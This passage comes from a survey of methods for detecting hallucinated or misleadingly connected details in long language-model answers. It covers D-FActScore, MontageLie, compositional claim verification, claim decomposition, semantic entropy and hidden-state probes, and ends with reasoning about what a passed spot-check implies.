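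To see how common such mergers are, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, they had models write a biography using only five short Wikipedia passages. These passages covered about two people with the name on average, and their titles often included details such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which gave the models enough information to keep the people apart.

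One biography also scored 100% although it combined three people named John Hemming. It began with the historian, who was born in Vancouver in 1935 and wrote about the Incas, then gave him the schooling of the second John Hemming and the physics degree of the third.

Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, has three steps:

1. Group the atomic facts that a reader would take to be about the same person.
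2. Find the person in Wikipedia who best matches each group.
3. Check every fact in the group against that person's page alone.

If the text has *n* atomic facts in *k* groups, and *s*ᵢ is the number of facts in group *i* that the matched person's page supports, then

D-FActScore = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) ÷ *n*

Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley contains ten true facts, six from the page of a swimmer by that name and four from the page of a coach by that name. A reader would think all ten described one man, so they form one group and are checked together, as in record linkage. The best match is the swimmer, whose page supports only six of the facts, so the score falls from 100% to 60%. A text that clearly describes two men called Hanley would form two groups and keep its 100%.

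Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People its facts come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The scores of the two open models fell by about 9 and 16 points. ChatGPT's fell by only 6, because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The new score also reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made each fact accurate but didn't distinguish the people from one another.

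An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but missed many of the mergers. Llama's score fell by only 9 points with the automated check, compared with 16 when people checked. In the automated test on all 500 names, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored less than one point higher than the 13-billion version. All these models date from 2023, but the problem persists, as Google's summary about Ashley MacIsaac showed.

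D-FActScore still weights all facts equally. A biography in which one fact in twenty is about a different person scores 95%, even if that fact is a conviction for a sex offence. To prevent that kind of harm, a checker should look at which facts failed rather than at the average.

The method also needs a source that distinguishes people who share a name, as Wikipedia does by giving each person a page. Chiang and Lee discuss a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia page but shares a name with other people on the web. Before checking the student's biography, a program would have to work out which LinkedIn profile and publications belong to the same person. If it combines different people's records, it can confirm a biography that mixes up the same people.

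D-FActScore only tests whether facts concern the same person, so it misses other false connections between them. Chiang and Lee themselves give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first.

### True events in a false order

A text can also imply a false cause without using a word like "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards his partner, Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. A rearranged version includes only events that happened, but it puts the outing before the violence, so Mike's violence looks like a response to what Amy did.

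Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 such stories, about half from summaries of books and half from recaps of TV episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into events. A program shuffled the events, and the model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. The shuffle reversed the order of 80–90% of event pairs in the easiest versions and only 5–15% in the hardest. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events is enough for the hardest level.

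Two annotators reviewed 200 of the rearranged stories. At every level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the same core events.

The checkers received both the story and the source text, which averaged 4,200 words, so they didn't have to search for evidence. The table gives the AUC, where guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
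| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole story | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole story | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing because it split the story into atomic facts. This removed the order of events, which was the only thing wrong with the story. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 64% when it read the whole story, so a weak model doesn't explain the result.

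Even 64% is poor, and it may be slightly inflated. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order, reached 54%, so small differences in wording apparently help identify some of the rearranged stories. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini retell stories in other ways, such as with flashbacks, without changing what happened. The checkers' scores barely changed, which is good if they processed the flashbacks correctly but less impressive if they were largely insensitive to order anyway.

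DoveScore, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, treats events differently from descriptions. "Octopuses have three hearts" is a description, so its place in the text doesn't matter. "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation" is an event. DoveScore first checks each fact against the source, then compares the order of the correct events in the story with their order in the source:

DoveScore = *α* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *α*) × *D*

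Here *α* is the share of facts that are events, *E* is the share of events that are correct, *D* is the share of descriptions that are correct, and *O* is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a story has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but 30% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 100%, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%.

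DoveScore beat FActScore by 15 points when both used the same model. But it beat GPT-4o-mini reading the whole story by only one point, and did slightly worse at the hardest level. The formula helps to explain this because it counts every reversed pair equally, although a single reversal can shift the blame from Mike to Amy. If only 10% of the pairs in the deceptive story above were reversed, it would score 92%, higher than the 90% for an honest story with its events in the right order but one of the eight mistaken.

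DoveScore's main advantage over a single verdict on the whole story is that it can show a reviewer which events are out of order. In practice, that could be more useful than one point of AUC.

The models in this test are old. The GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024, and the others come from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Current models would probably do better, but no MontageLie results for them seem to have been published, so how much better is unknown. A stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore, because even a perfect checker would mark every event as true once the events are separate and undated.

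### Claims that only combined evidence can refute

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on newer models in *When Verification Fails*. They studied what they call "compositionally infeasible" claims, which are scientific claims whose most prominent part is true and whose error shows only when the checker combines several pieces of evidence.

Suppose a trial report lists headaches in 12 of 100 patients on a drug and 6 of 50 on a placebo. A summary reads, "Twelve patients on the drug had headaches, a higher rate than on the placebo." The number twelve is in the report, and no sentence there contradicts the comparison, but the comparison is false because both rates are 12%.

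Liu and colleagues took true claims from three existing tests, which use clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. GPT-5-mini listed five facts that could be read directly from the evidence, then relationships that combine those facts, then conclusions that combine the relationships. It then made one relationship or conclusion false, for example by overgeneralising it, and left the five facts unchanged. After people removed ambiguous cases, about 200 false claims remained for each test. The researchers compared these with ordinary false claims from the same tests, which typically get a single number, name or trend wrong.

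The table averages the published results over the three tests.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Compositionally infeasible claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 75.1% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 87.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.8% | 93.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5% | 93.2% | 89.1% |

All four models were worse at rejecting the compositionally infeasible claims. Gemini 3 Flash fell sharply, from 87% to 61% on charts. GPT-5.4 fell by only 4 points on average. With about 200 claims per test, its drop on any one test could be chance, but the fact that it fell on all three makes the effect more credible. GPT-5.4 also did much better than GPT-4o-mini in every column, which is some reason to expect progress on MontageLie too.

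The two most successful models still rejected about three in ten true claims. On charts, GPT-5.4 rejected 44% of true claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude models' results to a general tendency to reject claims rather than to better reasoning. When one of these models flags a summary, there is good reason to check it again, because the summary may be accurate.

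The researchers then tested where the models went wrong. Giving them the relevant basic facts didn't consistently help, so failing to find the facts wasn't the main problem. Giving them the relationships between the facts helped somewhat, and adding the conclusions brought them close to a perfect score on trial reports and tables, though not on charts. The models apparently had trouble combining facts they already had.

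When told to list every part of a claim and accept the claim only if the evidence supported each part, Gemini 3 Flash rejected more of the compositionally infeasible claims but also more of the true ones. The instruction had much the same effect as moving a detector's cut-off. Training a small Qwen model on examples of this kind also made it reject more claims overall, without improving its reasoning.

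### Checking linked details together

Some newer checkers try to keep the connections that splitting removes. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) doesn't split every sentence. It first lists the names, dates and other entities in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects in a checkable way. In "A discovered B in 1970", for instance, it links A with B. It then uses the small network of links to decide how to check the sentence.

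If the network is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the program checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each link separately, but uses the full sentence as context so that it accounts for words such as "not" or "allegedly". If any link is refuted, the program treats the whole sentence as refuted. If some links remain unresolved, it combines neighbouring ones into a fuller claim and searches the web again.

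The developers tested ElementCheck on 5,020 sentences from 380 model-written answers, using claims that people had already checked. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-5.1. "Unsupported" covers refuted and unresolved sentences.

| Version | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, no second search | 16% | 5% |
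| GPT-4o-mini, second search wherever links stay unresolved | 52% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full ElementCheck | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, full ElementCheck | 80% | 33% |

The second search made the largest difference. Retrieving more evidence in the first search didn't help. The basic version caught 16% of the unsupported sentences with 10 search results, but only 11% with 20. Asking a targeted question about the doubtful part of a sentence seems to work better than gathering more material about the whole sentence.

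False alarms are still a problem. The published figures imply that about one sentence in five was unsupported, so about half of ElementCheck's flags with GPT-4o-mini would fall on supported sentences. The share would be more than 60% with GPT-5.1, because that model flags many more sentences.

The comparison with claim-by-claim checking is closer than the overall rankings suggest. On 2,468 sentences that every method had covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on each class, so guessing between two classes gives 50%.) ElementCheck was better when the checkers also had to tell refuted sentences from unresolved ones, a distinction that matters to anyone who might accuse an author of fabrication. It scored 57.1% against VeriScore's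 51.8%, where guessing gives 33%.

ElementCheck works on sentences, so it can miss a false connection between two of them. If a biography gives the swimmer's birth in its first sentence and the coach's death in its last, the evidence may support each sentence separately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only partly handles broader causal claims and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

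Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) built FactReasoner for cases where sources disagree. It splits an answer into atomic facts and compares each one with the passages retrieved for it and for all the other facts. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the fact, and the program combines these estimates into one probability.

In their example, one passage supports a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The fact starts at even odds. The supporting passage multiplies the odds by about 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and the contradicting one divides them by about 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). This leaves odds of about 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. The program gets 0.32 because it assumes a 1% chance that each passage is wrong. A third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, which changes the verdict from probably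 false to probably true.

On 157 human-labeled ChatGPT biographies, FactReasoner's estimate of the share of true facts was off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for a FActScore-style check using the same Llama model. Nearly all the improvement came from comparing each fact with passages found for other facts. Comparing the passages with one another added nothing on this dataset because most related passages agreed.

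FactReasoner connects facts to sources and sources to one another, but it doesn't connect the facts in an answer to one another. If it retrieved the pages for both Dick Hanleys, it might detect that they give different dates. It would then treat the pages as conflicting accounts of one man and estimate which was right, even though they describe two different men.

### Does splitting help or harm?

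Splitting can still be useful despite these failures. A whole-text verdict doesn't identify which detail is wrong, and a checker that reads a long passage at once may overlook a false date among thirty true ones. But Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some studies find splitting makes the final verdict more accurate, while others find it makes the verdict less accurate.

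*CREDENCE* (2026) cites two systems as evidence for splitting claims. ProgramFC, which breaks a complex claim into smaller questions, was more accurate than methods that check the claim whole, and using atomic facts in SAFE improved the evaluation of long answers. *QuanTemp* (2024), a test built from real claims about numbers, also found a benefit, especially for claims labelled "conflicting", where some parts are true and others false. Splitting seemed to help the program retrieve the right evidence for each part. Conflicting claims most resemble partial fabrications, so this result is more relevant here than an average over all claims would be.

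Other results are less favourable. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four atomic facts each and accepted a claim only if a document supported all of them. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while specialised checkers improved in some cases and got worse in others. The cost rose two- to fourfold. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, because some questions were about side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the main point.

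Some of the disagreement comes from how programs combine their verdicts on the parts of a claim. If every part has to pass, one mistaken verdict is enough to reject a true claim. To accept true claims as often as it would without splitting them, a program must therefore judge each part more accurately than it would judge the whole.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers another explanation for why splitting can help in one system and harm in another. It proposes that splitting helps only if each part has evidence that matches it and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. In its experiments, splitting improved results when the parts had perfect labels, but had no effect or made them worse when the labels contained errors.

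The best size for the pieces also seems to depend on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on the small pieces that FActScore's method produces, and trained a small program to choose how finely to split. A splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) had the highest average accuracy across six settings, 71.4%, but other methods were more accurate in several of them.

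The splitting itself is usually accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims that a model had split out of 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and 13 others needed the surrounding text to make sense. Even when a program copies every fact faithfully, it can lose what the facts meant together, and a claim-by-claim review of the splitting wouldn't detect that.

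Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone can even hide the error. For example, a program might replace "he" in "he died in 1970" with "Dick Hanley". The new sentence is easy to check and true of someone with that name, but it no longer shows that "he" was the man born in 1936. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to turn a claim into a checkable one.

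*TriQua* (2026) keeps the pieces small but attaches notes on time, place and cause to each. This works well for a sentence such as "The band broke up in 1980", where the date belongs to the event. It doesn't by itself reveal that two neighbouring facts describe different people.

Splitting is useful for finding false details, particularly when a claim is partly true and each part has its own evidence, but it is poorly suited to finding false connections. The clearest evidence is the MontageLie comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini scored 50% with splitting and 64% without it, although the test consisted entirely of lies that splitting can't detect. A sensible checker would examine the pieces and then reread the passage as a whole, but the second reading would add false alarms of its own.

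### What readers infer

A checker that tests every stated connection can still pass a misleading text, because readers infer things the text doesn't state. Chan and colleagues make this argument against programs that translate claims into formal logic and accept whatever follows from verified facts.

Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%" follows logically, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. But readers will think that other countries might face higher tariffs, and there is no evidence for this.

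Suppose tariffs for France will go up 10% whatever happens to interest rates. Then "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%" is true in formal logic, where an "if" statement counts as true whenever its second half is true. But most readers would conclude that lower interest rates would prevent the tariffs.

Chan and colleagues suggest a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists what readers would probably infer from a claim, the program checks those inferences too, and the claim's score falls if many of them lack support. Models often reason in the same loose ways as people, which is normally a flaw but would be useful here, so Chan and colleagues argue against training such models to follow strict logic.

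They also answer the objection that a fact-checker could keep the logical test and require claims to pass a second one. They reply that this would reject too much, because many reasonable inferences aren't logically valid. For example, when people hear that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates, they rightly understand that it might not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Another suggestion is to show users the chain of reasoning and let them decide, but few users would read it, and fewer would notice what it leaves implied.

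Someone might also object that liars don't need such contorted sentences, since a plain falsehood is more persuasive. Chan and colleagues answer that a model trained to get past a logical filter could learn to write them. This is possible, but they give no example of it. They argue from research into how people reason, and they don't test claim expansion or estimate how often logically sound statements mislead readers.

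Claim expansion could still help with the other failures, because it turns an implied connection into a claim that someone can check. For the Hanley biography, the expanded claim would be "the man born in 1936 died in 1970", which the swimmer's record could refute. For Amy's story, it would be "Mike became violent because Amy went out with John", which the real order of events rules out.

The hard part is listing the right inferences. A model might miss the one that matters or invent one that no reader would draw, and an invented inference would count against an honest author. Results on a related task suggest that both errors are common. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could recognise news previews that mislead by omission. Standard models missed many, while models that reasoned step by step caught more but raised more false alarms.

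Stating an inference explicitly also doesn't guarantee that it can be verified. If John fought with Marilyn on Monday and decided to leave her on Tuesday, the order is right, but there may be no record of whether the fight was the reason, which would leave that claim unresolved.

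## Can the model's own signals mark the invented details?

The checks so far compare an answer with something outside it, such as a publication index, a cited source or Wikipedia. But some details, like the 214 nurses in the Tulving answer, have nothing to be compared with. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of invention in the model itself. They either ask the same question several times and see which details change, or examine the numbers the model computes while it writes. Both approaches can point to a single doubtful detail in a mostly true answer. But they mostly measure the model's uncertainty, which can be low even when a detail is false.

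### Asking again

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) compares each sentence of an answer with several new answers to the same prompt. The new answers should mostly repeat a fact the model has memorised, but an invented number will tend to change, since many other numbers were about equally likely. The method needs no database, and it works on chatbots whose internals are secret.

The simplest score for a claim is the share of new answers that support it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure of how widely the answers differ in meaning. Their program asks a question several times, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

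semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

This version is for models whose probabilities aren't available. The main version weights each answer by its probability, and the two performed similarly.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for the details of the invented Tulving study.

| Detail | The ten answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal | *Memory & Cognition* every time | 0 |
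| Sample size | 214 three times, 120 twice, and 36, 48, 64, 96 and 180 once each | 1.83 |

The second figure is −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.83. The highest possible value for ten answers is 2.30, so the model is close to picking sample sizes at random.

Semantic entropy flags the number that no element check could test. It also passes the journal, although Tulving never published such a study there. The question "Which journal published Tulving's study of nurses?" presupposes that the study exists, and the model may keep naming the same journal because it is the most plausible reply. To expose the false connection, the program would have to ask whether Tulving ran such a study, and the model might consistently get that wrong too.

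The grouping step can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct date.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 79% for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, which treats every paraphrase as a disagreement, had an AUC of 69%. The answers were one sentence long, and most had a single fact to get right.

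### One bad detail in a good answer

A single score for a long answer can hide an invented detail. The Tulving answer has six details. If five never change across the ten samples and the reported sample size has an entropy of 1.83, the average entropy is 0.31. An answer in which nine of the ten samples agree on each of six details has an average of 0.33, so it looks slightly more suspicious than the answer with the nearly random number.

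Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, tested the alternative of judging a sentence by its worst fact. Their program splits each sentence into facts such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure" and scores each fact by the share of new answers that lack it. The table compares the two ways of combining those scores, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. Random guessing would score roughly the share of sentences that are bad.

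| Test set | Random guessing | Average of the facts | Worst fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 73.0% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| Answers on varied subjects | 21.7% | 36.2% | 48.5% |

The worst-fact rule helped a lot in the second set, where most sentences were sound, but made almost no difference to the biographies, where nearly three-quarters of the sentences were bad. This is consistent with averaging mainly hiding isolated errors, though the two sets differ in other ways. Two other versions of the method also did better with the worst-fact rule on both sets. However, the rule raises more false alarms on sentences with many facts.

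Identifying the specific suspect facts also helped with repairs. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies from memory. After correction, 23% of sentences were factual when GPT-4o received no hints, 25% when it received a list of suspect sentences and 31% when it received a list of suspect facts. Most sentences stayed wrong even with the list of suspect facts, presumably because the model didn't know the right answers.

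Checking a claim against new answers is also difficult because a new answer may not mention the claim at all. One biography might describe a person's family and the next their career. If an omission counts as disagreement, a true but minor detail looks invented. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by turning each claim into questions and asking the model to answer them. They tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, and it did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

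A remedy that takes less computation is to count only the new answers that support or contradict the claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared this with many other scores, including some that turn claims into questions. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, and testing whether each new answer supports the claim did at least as well as the more complex methods.

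*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes a more complex method, which builds a network of claims and answers and rates the best-connected claims as most reliable. It beat simpler scores by about 7% in its developers' own tests. Jiang and colleagues also used the scores to remove doubtful claims and write a new answer from the rest. When 95% of their claims were correct, these answers contained 70% more true claims than those from earlier methods.

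### Flagging details as the model writes

Generating ten new answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and asking a separate question about every claim takes even more. A probe is a classifier that needs much less compute, because it works on hidden states that the model computes anyway. It can also flag a name or date as soon as it appears.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented entities, meaning names, dates, citations and similar details. They wrote more than 20,000 prompts asking for detailed answers about science, medicine, law and famous people, and some of the prompts requested references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the models' answers and labelled it supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information.

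The simplest probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1:

score = *σ*(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the token's hidden state at a layer near the end of the model, **w** and *b* are weights learned in training, and *σ* is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own layers. These additions can change what the model writes unless the training penalises such changes.

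The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own wording was.

| Method | AUC, long answers | Invented details caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUC, trivia answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 70.6% | 30.1% | 81.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 71.4% | 39.2% | 81.0% |
| Simple probe | 86.7% | 64.5% | 94.8% |
| LoRA probe | 90.5% | 72.3% | 98.3% |

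Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite, with semantic entropy beating a probe by about 10 points. But they trained that probe on only 400 examples per question set, and it got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 examples, most of them long answers with a label for each detail. The kind of example also matters, since probes trained only on trivia were about 10 points worse on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

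Even 90.5% isn't enough for unsupervised use. Suppose one entity in ten is invented. At the cut-off in the table, the LoRA probe would catch 72% of the invented entities and wrongly flag 10% of the real ones, so only about 44% of its flags would be correct. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a score rose too high, but they lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced hallucinations meaningfully.

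Errors in the labels also limit the result. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. They also counted details marked "insufficient information" as hallucinated, which groups unresolved details with refuted ones. A probe trained on these labels may learn to flag true details that are hard to find on the web.

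The method is weakest when the details are real but the connection between them is false. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real academy and a real year, so it is false only if the person wasn't elected then. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase like this, which gave the probes some examples to learn from, but half of all marked passages were at most five tokens long. Obeso and colleagues call such errors the core limitation of their approach. The biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley is an extreme case, because every name and date in it is real.

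*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the AI company Goodfire, uses one probe to find each checkable claim and another to predict whether it is hallucinated. The paper reports an AUC of 94% for the second probe on Google's Gemma-3-12B when the test supplied the exact boundaries of each claim. In live use, the first probe had to find those boundaries, and further training had changed the model. Under those conditions, 85% of the flags were correct, but the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

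When the probes flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. It corrected 22% of the hallucinations the probes caught, retracted 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly. The complete system still produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, largely because the model made fewer mistakes once its answer contained a correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so any consistent errors it makes would affect both the training and the evaluation.

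Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried the harder task of finding the exact token where a false passage begins. Their probes had an AUC of about 90% on SmolLM2, a small model, but only 265 of its 10,985 test tokens began a false passage. With so few targets, the most precise version was correct for 54% of the tokens it flagged and found 23% of the starting points.

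### Do probes work on other models?

Users of a closed chatbot can't see its hidden states, but they can give its answer to an open model and run a probe on that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models and found that a probe trained on one model was usually only 2 to 4 percentage points worse on text written by another. Gupta and Buscaldi found that a second model could match or beat the model that wrote the text at locating the errors in it, even if the second model was smaller. So at least part of the signal can be detected without access to the model that wrote the text.

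The second model's knowledge still matters. In their test, Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models worked better, and that every probe did better on text from smaller models. They suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognise a larger model's true statements. If so, an open model may flag obscure facts that a leading chatbot got right.

Moving the probe itself to another model is harder. *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors based on internal representations often transfer poorly, and attributes this to the representations meaning different things in different models. *HalluWord* (2026) addresses this by learning to translate one model's hidden states into another's, without any new hallucination labels. Across 30 pairings of six models, the transferred probes averaged 84.9% on a combined precision and recall score. But these models describe images, and all six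 processed the same ready-made answers, so the result may not extend to invented facts in ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues found that a probe can also fail to transfer from one citation field to another within the same model, so a probe for whole references needs examples of errors in every field.

### A true and a false claim in one sentence

In most tests, a detector can do well by recognising answers that are bad throughout. Kletz and colleagues made this harder by combining two claims from a human fact-checked collection in each sentence. They made 1,000 sentences automatically by joining one true and one false claim with "while". They wrote another 100 by hand, 25 for each combination of true and false, in which the two claims share a subject or theme.

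Five small open models then judged the sentences from memory. Asking them to correct a sentence generally worked better than asking them to mark the false part. An answer counted as right only if the model changed every false claim and left every true one alone, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. A vote among the five models did best on the automatic sentences, at 56%, and Mistral did best on the handwritten ones, at 48%.

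The table shows the share of handwritten sentences that three of the models got right.

| Sentence | Mistral | Ministral | DeepSeek-Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both claims false | 64% | 48% | 16% |
| False, then true | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| True, then false | 68% | 48% | 8% |
| Both claims true | 28% | 52% | 84% |

Mistral leads partly because it changes claims readily. It altered at least one claim in 18 of the 25 entirely true sentences. DeepSeek-Qwen left most true sentences alone but got only 8% of the mixed ones right. Mistral also did much better when the true claim came first, but each row has 25 sentences, so chance could account for some of that difference.

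One handwritten sentence says that Vincent van Gogh came from Slovenia, which borders the Adriatic Sea. Four models replaced Slovenia with the Netherlands and then changed the Adriatic to the North Sea. The new sentence is true, but Kletz and colleagues counted the second change as a mistake because it altered a correct claim about Slovenia. A checker that only compares the two versions would conclude that both details were wrong.

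Constructed sentences like these differ from most real answers. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions*, instead used 400 real conversations from 2023 and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 responses. But their labels apply to whole responses, so a detector that flags a response because of a true detail gets full credit if something else in it is false.

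### Confident errors and uncertain truths

Repeated sampling can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. If the training text contained a common misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

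Training a model to follow instructions can have a similar effect. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that such models may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain. A low uncertainty score then reflects this training as much as the model's knowledge.

Semantic entropy can also miss inventions that build on an earlier one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models, the later claims were almost four times as common, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower, probably because the model treats its earlier invention as settled and writes details that fit. Any fixed cut-off will probably catch a smaller share of the later inventions than of the first ones. If a checker flags one detail in a passage,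 the details that follow it deserve a closer look, even if their entropy is low.

The opposite error, flagging a true detail as invented, affects rare facts. If a paper's page numbers appeared only once in a model's training data, the model may get them right in only two answers out of ten. The correct answers would then look as doubtful as the wrong ones. This error is likely to be most common for local history, small journals and little-known people, which are also the subjects on which a web search is least likely to confirm what an honest author wrote.

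Probes can in principle catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, because their training labels come from outside the model. But probes require the model's hidden states, which only the developer of a closed chatbot can access. Its users can instead resample the answer or run it through an open model, though these methods have different weaknesses.

A flagged detail is still unresolved, because neither method provides evidence about the world. The flags are most useful for deciding what to look up first. In the Tulving answer, a reader who saw a flag on the 214 nurses would know to look for the study itself.

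## What does a passed check say about the details left unchecked?

Most readers check a few details of a long answer and trust the rest if those are right. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the errors are spread. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the extremes, assuming the checks are always accurate.

In the first case, half of all answers are careful, with 2% of their details wrong, and half are careless, with 30% wrong. The reader can't tell which kind an answer is, so the chance that any one detail is wrong starts at 16%, the average. The reader checks five details, and all five are right. A careful answer passes five checks 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a careless one passes only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The chance that this answer is careful is therefore 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.17), or 84%. The chance that the next detail is wrong falls to about 6% (0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 30%).

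In the second case, every answer gets its well-known details right, but 30% of the obscure details, which nobody can check, are wrong. The reader again checks five details and finds them correct. Because the details that can be checked are always correct, an obscure detail still has a 30% chance of being wrong.

Real answers probably fall in between. Suppose careful answers get 1% of well-known details and 5% of obscure ones wrong, while careless answers get 3% of well-known details and 50% of obscure ones wrong. The last two rows of the table use these figures, this time assuming that the reader can check some of the obscure details.

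| How errors fall | Details that passed | Risk on the next obscure detail, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together, on any kind of detail | Any five | 16% | 6% |
| Only on obscure details | Five well-known ones | 30% | 30% |
| Together, but mostly on obscure details | Five well-known ones | 27.5% | 26% |
| Together, but mostly on obscure details | Five obscure ones | 27.5% | 7% |

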